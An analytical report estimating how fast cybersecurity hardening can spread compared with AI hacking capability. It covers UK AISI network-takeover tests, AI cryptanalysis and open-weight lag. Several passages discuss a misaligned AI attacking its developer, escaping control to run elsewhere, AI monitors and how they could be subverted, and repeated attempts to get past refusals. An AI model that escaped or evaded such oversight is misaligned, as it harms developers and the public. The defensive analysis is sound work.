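The next table estimates how long a major change would take to reach 90% adoption under four sets of assumptions. Each column adds to the assumptions in the one before it.

| Type of system | Past pace | AI removes engineering cost | AI also tests and installs | Governments also enforce deadlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browsers, phones, large clouds | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
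| Professionally run servers | 8 years | 7 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Small organisations, unmaintained devices | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Long-lived industrial equipment | 18 years | 18 years | 18 years | 9 years |

Speeding up engineering with AI saves little time in this table because most of the engineering happens before the table starts counting. The one year saved on servers is a guess at how much AI would help operators find old cryptography and rewrite old applications. The savings would be larger if the table counted from the first experiment. Chrome took almost eight years to go from first testing post-quantum cryptography to enabling it by default, and AI could probably have saved several of those years.

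**Testing and installation.** The third column shows how long hardening would take if AI let servers change as quickly as browsers do and brought small organisations' own systems up to date within six years. Abandoned devices would then determine how long that group takes. There is little evidence that AI has sped up installation so far, so these effects are assumptions. AI wouldn't help owners of old phones that can't take the update, so the first row stays at four years.

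**Deadlines.** The three-year estimate for servers is based on the year-2000 repairs, most of which organisations made between 1996 and 1999. The nine-year estimate for industrial equipment assumes a rule that makes owners retire machines at ten years old if they can't be upgraded, which would be very expensive. An unenforced order would achieve much less, judging by the eight years US agencies took to sign 88% of their domains with DNSSEC.

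Government deadlines for post-quantum encryption are converging on 2030, according to *Post-quantum regulations converge on 2030* (Gayton, 2026). But operators can meet those deadlines only if suppliers have products ready for them to install. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a study in which MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, found that suppliers were shipping post-quantum key agreement but lagging on signatures.

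The estimates for servers and small organisations depend most on whether somebody can install a change without waiting for each owner to act. For servers, this saves three years, while cheap engineering saves one. The estimate for industrial equipment depends most on how long machines last. It is 18 years if they last 20 years, nine if they last ten, and 27 if they last 30.

### Could hardening go faster than the precedents?

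There is good reason to think that future rollouts will be faster, because past ones depended on scarce labour. A small company with one administrator had to choose between a security upgrade and keeping the email running, and AI may soon do both. This argument is strong for small organisations and for old software that nobody has time to rewrite. It is weaker for DNSSEC, which large cloud companies could easily have staffed but mostly chose not to adopt.

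The threats also used to seem remote. A company that ignored IPv6 or quantum computers lost nothing that year, whereas AI that can break into networks is already a danger. Chrome's decision in December 2026 to reject certain certificates from authorities that sign with P-256, a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography, shows how fast a gatekeeper can move when it is worried.

In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) found that about 23% of unexpired certificates depend on such an authority, and Google puts the share at 25%. If the plan works, nearly a quarter of the web's certificates will move to different authority keys in about 100 days, much faster than any rollout in the tables above. Google's own certificate authority has the most work to do, at a time of year when many companies avoid changing their systems.

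However, this is close to the easiest possible case. Three organisations are responsible for nearly all of the affected certificates, and most of those would expire before the deadline anyway. The replacement keys use algorithms that browsers already accept, and the rule doesn't cover the website's own key, which can still be P-256. WannaCry showed that urgency alone doesn't guarantee that everyone else will act.

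More companies now see this as urgent. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed a faster move to post-quantum encryption (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). These companies control a large part of the first group and run many of the servers in the second. They have much less influence over a water utility's pumps or a router whose manufacturer has closed down.

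Many flaws need only a patch, whereas DNSSEC and IPv6 needed new standards and cooperation between strangers. They are therefore poor guides to how quickly a company will fix a bug in its own server. That is a good reason not to use their speeds for all hardening, and it is why the short ends of most ranges come from patching. But even patching can be slow, and Qualys's customers still had 9% of their cases open after a year.

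### Could it go slower?

Each precedent was one fairly narrow change, while a hardened system needs many. Suppose five changes each reach 90% of servers. If servers that miss one change are no more likely to miss another, only 59% have all five (0.9⁵). If the same servers miss every change, 90% have all five. The real figure is probably closer to 90%, because the same few owners tend to neglect everything and a single update can contain many fixes. But login systems, old applications and network equipment often need separate projects, which compete for the same staff.

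Some flaws are in the hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, which let programs steal data by exploiting how processors guess what to do next. Software updates reduced the danger but slowed some computers, and a full remedy required redesigning the chips. AI can help design better chips, but computer owners still have to buy them.

Successful rollouts are over-represented in the estimates. The longest estimates in the first three rows are based on post-quantum encryption and HTTPS, which both spread unusually well. If DNSSEC signing were the precedent for servers instead, the table would have no date for 90%. This bias affects the patching figures less, because Qualys followed its customers' cases whether or not anyone fixed them. But its customers are probably better than average at patching.

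New code may add flaws as fast as people remove old ones. If programmers add a flaws a year, and each lasts L years on average before somebody fixes it, the number present at any time settles at

N = a × L

If 1,000 new flaws appear each year and last two and a half years on average, there are 2,500 flaws at any given time. If AI triples the amount of new code without making it any safer, that number rises to 7,500. To keep it at 2,500, people would have to cut the average lifetime to ten months.

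AI-written code could have fewer flaws than the code people wrote before, though. Companies can have AI write in memory-safe languages and check the code before release, which costs far less than repairing it on millions of machines afterwards. Android's experience with Rust suggests that the number of flaws could fall a great deal even as the amount of code grows. Whether safer code outweighs the growth in code will depend on whether the many new people who can now produce software with AI bother with those checks.

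### What if the new technology breaks?

The estimates assume that a change is still secure when the rollout finishes. Two cases from 2026 show that this isn't guaranteed.

HAWK was a candidate in NIST's search for more post-quantum signature schemes. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) notes that many people saw it as a successor to Falcon, one of the schemes NIST had already chosen. HAWK had been through two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography.

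HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in the lattice that nobody had exploited. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that an attacker can use this symmetry to recover the secret key by searching for short vectors in about half as many dimensions. The work required for the search grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended.

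The attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but longer keys would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

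Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. If the attack had come five years later, operators might have been halfway through installing it.

AI has weakened cryptography that was already in use. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made it cheaper to forge signatures and factor keys in RSA-1024, an old form of RSA with 1,024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

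The forgery is still difficult. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, estimates that one forged signature takes four billion queries, or 46 days at 1,000 queries a second. But attacks are getting easier, and the systems that still use such short keys are mostly old ones whose owners never finished the last upgrade.

The weaknesses that US agencies announced in December may be more serious. Unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI had found them separately, according to the Associated Press' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* (2026), and the companies didn't name the affected algorithms.

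The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the US National Security Agency told organisations to look for. He concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Chrome's decision to reject P-256 authorities fits his conclusion, but Google gave no specific reason for it (Martin, 2026, *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*).

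If Valsorda is right, the post-quantum rollout has lost part of its safety margin before finishing. Browsers usually combine ML-KEM with X25519, an older key agreement that uses a 256-bit curve. In that case, ML-KEM would have to provide most of the protection by itself.

ML-KEM also relies on a structured lattice, whose repeating pattern makes keys smaller. On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical results that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes the company as saying the results have no practical consequences today and that it still considers ML-KEM one of the strongest algorithms available.

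The longer a rollout takes, the more likely it is that such a discovery will make the technology insecure before the rollout ends. If a new technology had a 5% chance each year of becoming insecure (an invented figure), it would have an 81% chance of staying secure through a four-year rollout but only a 40% chance through an 18-year one.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), replies optimistically that AI has become good at breaking cryptographic schemes at almost the best possible time, because standards bodies are now considering many new ones. Reviewers can reject weak designs before anyone depends on them, as happened with HAWK. People have broken candidates too, including SIKE, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

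This reply is convincing for schemes still under review, as long as people can check what the models find. Claude found its best attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher in a week, but two researchers needed almost a month to confirm that it worked. The reply doesn't help with cryptography already on billions of devices. Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that, for those devices, the best measure of readiness is how easily an organisation can swap one algorithm for another.

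Some organisations are better prepared for this than others. Hurst counted the elliptic-curve certificates that authorities use to issue website certificates. SSL.com had 48 that used larger curves and four that used P-256, so it can switch its customers to certificates it already has. All nine of Google's used P-256. Organisations that build in the ability to switch spend more at first, but it would make every later replacement quicker.

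### Does 90% adoption give 90% of the protection?

It depends on whether the attacker needs one particular system or many systems of any kind. A spy who wants a company's designs may need only one weak machine on its network. A criminal who floods websites with traffic from hacked devices needs thousands of them but doesn't care whose they are.

The table below shows the difference, assuming that unprotected machines are scattered at random and that any one of them would let the spy in.

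| Share of machines protected | Chance that a 50-machine network has a weak one | Weak machines per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 500,000 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 100,000 |
| 99% | 39% | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 5% | 1,000 |

Going from 50% to 90% adoption removes four-fifths of the machines available to the criminal but barely slows the spy. Almost all of the protection against the spy comes after 90%, which is usually the slowest part of a rollout. In practice, weak machines cluster in badly run networks, so a well-run company does better than the table suggests and a neglected one does worse.

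For some harms, protection grows roughly in line with adoption. Each connection that uses post-quantum key agreement is one fewer that an eavesdropper can record now and decrypt later, whether or not other people adopt it. But the benefit also depends on whose connections are still exposed, since a diplomat's connection may matter more than a million visits to a weather site.

Partial adoption can also do better than that against a program that spreads by itself. Suppose each infected computer would infect five others before somebody cleaned it, if all of them were vulnerable. If a share p has the patch, it infects only

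R = 5 × (1 − p)

At 80% adoption R is 1, and at higher adoption the outbreak dies out, so 90% adoption protects many unpatched computers too. This works only if people clean infected computers fairly quickly, because a program that stays on a computer for months has time to find the unpatched 10%.

Even 99% adoption may give very little protection against forged signatures, since an attacker can still fool any device that accepts the old kind.

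Defenders can limit the damage an attacker can do through one weak machine. For example, a company can divide its network so that someone who breaks into a printer can't reach the payroll. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, recommends going further for industrial systems by working out which functions must never fail and ensuring that no computer can cause the worst failures.

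For example, a mechanical valve that opens when the pressure gets too high protects a boiler even if an attacker controls every computer in the plant. An engineer could fit one at the next planned shutdown, without waiting 18 years for the control system to wear out, so the most dangerous equipment needn't be the last to become safer. The valve doesn't stop an attacker from shutting the plant down or stealing data, and someone has to redesign each plant separately.

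## Could hardening finish before dangerous AI capability arrives?

Society as a whole probably won't finish hardening its systems before dangerous AI capability arrives. AI can already break into a hardened test network without human help, while most major security rollouts have taken years. Defenders have a better chance of finishing urgent patches and securing a short list of critical systems in time, because such work has sometimes taken only months.

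### Three deadlines

Hardening finishes in time if the systems an attacker wants can withstand AI by the time the attacker has it. Different attackers will get AI that can break into well-defended networks at different times, so at least three dates matter:

- A leading AI company has a model with this ability.
- An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, has it too.
- A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, is in a position to use the ability against people.

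Defenders have the most time before the open-weight date. Until then, a company that keeps its best model on its own servers can refuse harmful requests and choose who gets access. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to talk it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would still have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, though OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. Open-weight models have no such protection, because anyone with the parameters can remove the safeguards.

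A misaligned AI could leave defenders no time. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so an AI could attack its own developer's network as soon as it became capable. This might never happen if developers manage to give their models the goals they intend.

### What the British tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can take over simulated computer networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a small company network with weak defences. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

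A newer version of the same model finished in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also took over a simulated industrial control system in three of ten, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one family of models.

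AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and nobody planted a way in for the models to find. The results below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

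| Model | Successful runs | Typical time | Typical cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, had expected the network to "hold for a lot longer".

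The test was in some ways easier than a real attack on a well-run company. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on.

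The absence of defenders is probably the most important difference. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, which might have given an alert security team time to notice the intrusion and stop it. The setup error is a weaker reason for comfort, because real networks have such errors too, and specialists who had spent five months on the job missed this one.

The security company Irregular found a similar jump in ability in tests on real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

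At least one leading company has therefore reached the first date or come very close to it. The Zero Energy result also raises the standard for hardening, because that network already followed many of the practices security specialists recommend. Bringing every company up to its level would take years, and even then their defenses might not keep out this kind of AI if nobody was monitoring their networks.

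### How much AI progress fits into a rollout?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the longest time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

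Dividing a rollout's length by the doubling time shows how much AI would improve during the rollout. The last two rows of the table use the estimates for major changes that assume the past pace continues.

| Rollout | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent patches, first 90% of cases | 9 months | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Post-quantum key agreement, 10% to 90% at its early pace | 1.9 years | 6.3 | 3.3 |
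| HTTPS page loads, 10% to 90% | 5.5 years | 18 | 9 |
| Major change on servers, to 90% | 8 years | 27 | 14 |
| Major change on industrial equipment, to 90% | 18 years | 60 | 31 |

Eighteen more doublings would take the time horizon from 27 hours to several thousand years of full-time work. This is not a forecast, since the trend could slow or the measure could stop making sense long before then. But the choice of doubling time hardly affects the conclusion, because even at the old pace, AI would improve enormously during a rollout as long as that of HTTPS. The most optimistic estimate for servers is three years, which is ten doublings at the current pace, and it assumes that AI installs the changes and governments enforce deadlines.

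Uncertainty about METR's measurements makes little difference here. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the estimated date of a given capability by only about four months.

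*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that some doublings in time horizon are easier than others. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was a much smaller step for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but current models are well past that easier range.

A more serious objection is that the benchmark tasks may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The trends imply that in September 2026 the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Using Naam's ratios, the figure for real work is about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine minutes in Google's. Naam argues that real work is messier than tasks a computer can grade.

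Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do everything, but it also suggests that AI may help attackers more than defenders. An attacker's AI can usually check whether it has broken in, much as a model can check whether its code passes a test. Updating every machine in a hospital without disrupting patient care is closer to the messy work that AI still does badly.

The trend could also speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to three times. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, though Anthropic redacted some of the evidence.

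AISI's results can be compared with how fast defenders apply fixes, without relying on time horizons. About seven months passed between Mythos Preview's first success on the weak network and GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on the hardened one. Qualys's customers take about as long to close 88% of their urgent cases, even though fixes for those cases already exist.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

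Ee and Kraprayoon estimated in June 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by about eight months. If the same lag applies to hacking, an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview's April result in about December 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra's result in about July 2027. These dates are rough because the eight-month lag is estimated from past trends.

Faster progress could shorten the lag. When one doubling took seven months, an eight-month lag was a little over one doubling, but a doubling now takes only about four months. If open-weight developers stay that far behind in ability, defenders have about half as long as the usual estimate suggests. The lag could instead grow if leading companies stop releasing their best models, because rivals can train on a released model's answers. Ee and Kraprayoon think such copying is very hard to prevent. They add that a hostile government could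 also build its own model, so outsiders would have one by the time an equivalent open-weight model is released, if not sooner.

Eight months is long enough for well-equipped companies to install most patches that already exist, but not to find and fix all the other flaws and install those patches too. Nearly seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had fixed 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Adoption of a new protocol would barely have begun after eight months.

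### Could defence speed up too?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks pessimistic forecasts underestimate defenders. In 2025 he replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates and misaligned AI may end up killing almost everyone. He objected that the scenario gives the hostile AI extraordinary abilities while everyone else's defences improve very little. If AI advances that fast, defenders will have powerful AI too, and he expects computer security to favour them in the end.

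There is good reason to agree with Buterin about the end point, because once developers fix a flaw and users install the new version, attackers can't use that flaw again. AI can also check new code before release. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox show how quickly developers can remove flaws. But Buterin's argument doesn't establish who will be ahead in 2027. An attacker can use a better model the day it becomes available, while a defender with the same model still has to get the fixes installed on other people's machines.

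Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, wants AI to build systems that come with mathematical proofs of security. A proof can show that a program will never do certain things, such as reading another user's files, and a computer can check each step. People rarely write these proofs because a proof can take far more work than the program itself. Omohundro argues that powerful AI will find almost any flaw in ordinary systems, and that AI can do the work of proving new systems secure.

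One critic replied that even with powerful AI, this would take at least five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Five to ten years is 17 to 33 doublings at the current pace. The engineering might now go faster than the critic expected, since AI translated Bun's half a million lines of code in 11 days. But much of the critic's argument was about people's habits and physical infrastructure, which AI has changed far less. Omohundro conceded that people's reactions are hard to predict, and suspected that people won't make such large changes until AI has caused disasters.

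A proof also covers only the properties someone thought to specify. Proving every program on Zero Energy correct might not have caught the setup error, unless somebody had also specified how the whole network should be configured.

It isn't clear who would pay for this. Fixing open-source software benefits everyone who uses it, so each company has a reason to let others pay. A rough calculation puts the cost of fixing most vulnerabilities in open-source software at a median of $1.9 billion, with a 90% range of $31 million to $168 billion. This excludes the cost of people to supervise the AI and review its patches. The range is too wide to budget from, but the $1.4 billion that Operation Patchlight asked for is close to the median, while Anthropic's $35 million fund is near the bottom of the range. Waiting would save money because AI keeps getting cheaper, but it would also use up the months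 before open-weight models catch up.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a different argument in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. Organisations already know of many good security practices that they don't follow, because these take too much labour. AI could make the practices affordable. Shlegeris mainly has AI companies in mind, and the danger that an employee steals a model. For example:

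- An AI could read every command that staff enter and block the most suspicious ones until a person had checked them.
- Staff could describe a change to a system in plain English and have an AI make it, so that they no longer needed the power to make it themselves.
- An AI could write the detailed rules that limit each program to the files it needs, which people find slow and annoying.

Shlegeris suggests that a company could use the same methods to have an AI it trusts watch one it doesn't. This makes the methods especially relevant to the third date, since a misaligned AI would probably start inside a developer's network. A company can also adopt them without waiting for anyone else, as companies did with SSH.

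Several people who commented on the article thought it made the job sound too easy. One pointed out that an AI can't monitor activity a company doesn't record, and that many companies don't keep the necessary logs. Staff also resist rules that slow them down. Another warned that attackers would target the security AI itself and, if they took it over, could use it to delete evidence or block investigators. These are reasons to keep people and separate records outside the AI's control. They don't show that monitoring is useless, and an AI company has more money and skilled staff to solve such problems than a water utility does.

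### Ways to gain time

AI companies can give defenders early access to a model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. OpenAI has given vetted defenders access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work. Ee and Kraprayoon compare early access to a lockdown early in a pandemic, which helps only if people use the extra time to make and distribute a vaccine. The drawbacks of early access are that the public waits longer for the model's benefits and outsiders can't easily check its developer's claims.

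They worry mainly that hospitals and utilities can't do much with a powerful model by itself. Somebody has to turn it into a tool that works with their equipment, test it safely, and help staff install it. They recommend sending engineers to work alongside the operators. They also cite UPGRADE, a US government programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. One of its teams is building simulated hospitals to test the tools. Such programmes deal with installation, but $40 million is small for a country with thousands of hospitals.

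A company can also delay a model's release, which postpones misuse by the public and may slow rivals who would have trained on the model's answers. The delay doesn't protect anyone from a misaligned AI that the company is already using internally.

Pausing training would push back all three dates if every leading developer did it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and a pause at one company doesn't stop the others.

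Three days is about 3% of a doubling time, far too short for any rollout in the table. If all the leading developers had stopped for six weeks, the gain could have been closer to six weeks. Qualys's customers close about two-thirds of their urgent cases in that time. The pause may be more useful inside Anthropic, which can use the time to secure the network where it will train and run the next model.

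Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that even a small speed-up could bring a protective technology into use before the danger it is meant to counter. It adds that an organisation can often speed up a defence by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require many developers to agree. For example, a hospital that installs its updates three days sooner gains as much time against attackers as Anthropic's pause gave it, without having to persuade any AI company to stop.

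### Would securing a few critical systems be enough?

If there isn't time to harden everything, defenders have to choose what to protect first. Ee and Kraprayoon would start with energy, water, transport and communications, along with the systems that control nuclear weapons. They would also favour services that take a long time to restore. A power grid with good fail-safes might be back within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. Their list also includes widely used software and security products, and cloud companies that can protect many customers at once.

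The year-2000 repairs suggest that a short list of critical systems can be fixed quickly. US agencies increased the share of their critical systems that were ready from half to 92% in seven months, slightly less than the estimated open-weight lag, but only after years of preparation. A government that started making its list in December 2026 would probably not finish hardening those systems by July 2027, though it could protect the most dangerous ones by then.

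Critical systems also include some of the equipment that takes longest to replace. In the time available, operators would mostly have to disconnect it from other networks, watch it closely, and add mechanical safeguards like a boiler's pressure valve.

Whether this would be enough depends on the attacker. A misaligned AI trying to escape its developer's control would need somewhere else to run, so the most important places to secure against it are AI companies and large cloud services, which are few and among the fastest to change their systems. Criminals with an open-weight model, however, would move on to schools, small hospitals and local businesses. Securing critical systems first could therefore prevent many of the worst disasters but leave much ordinary crime.

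The safety of a critical system also depends on the devices that connect it to other networks. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the four most commonly exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in equipment at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. The hacking group Volt Typhoon used flaws in such products to get into many critical American networks. Operators would have to fix this equipment early, but the median fix for serious flaws in Cisco's IOS XE took almost all of the eight months.
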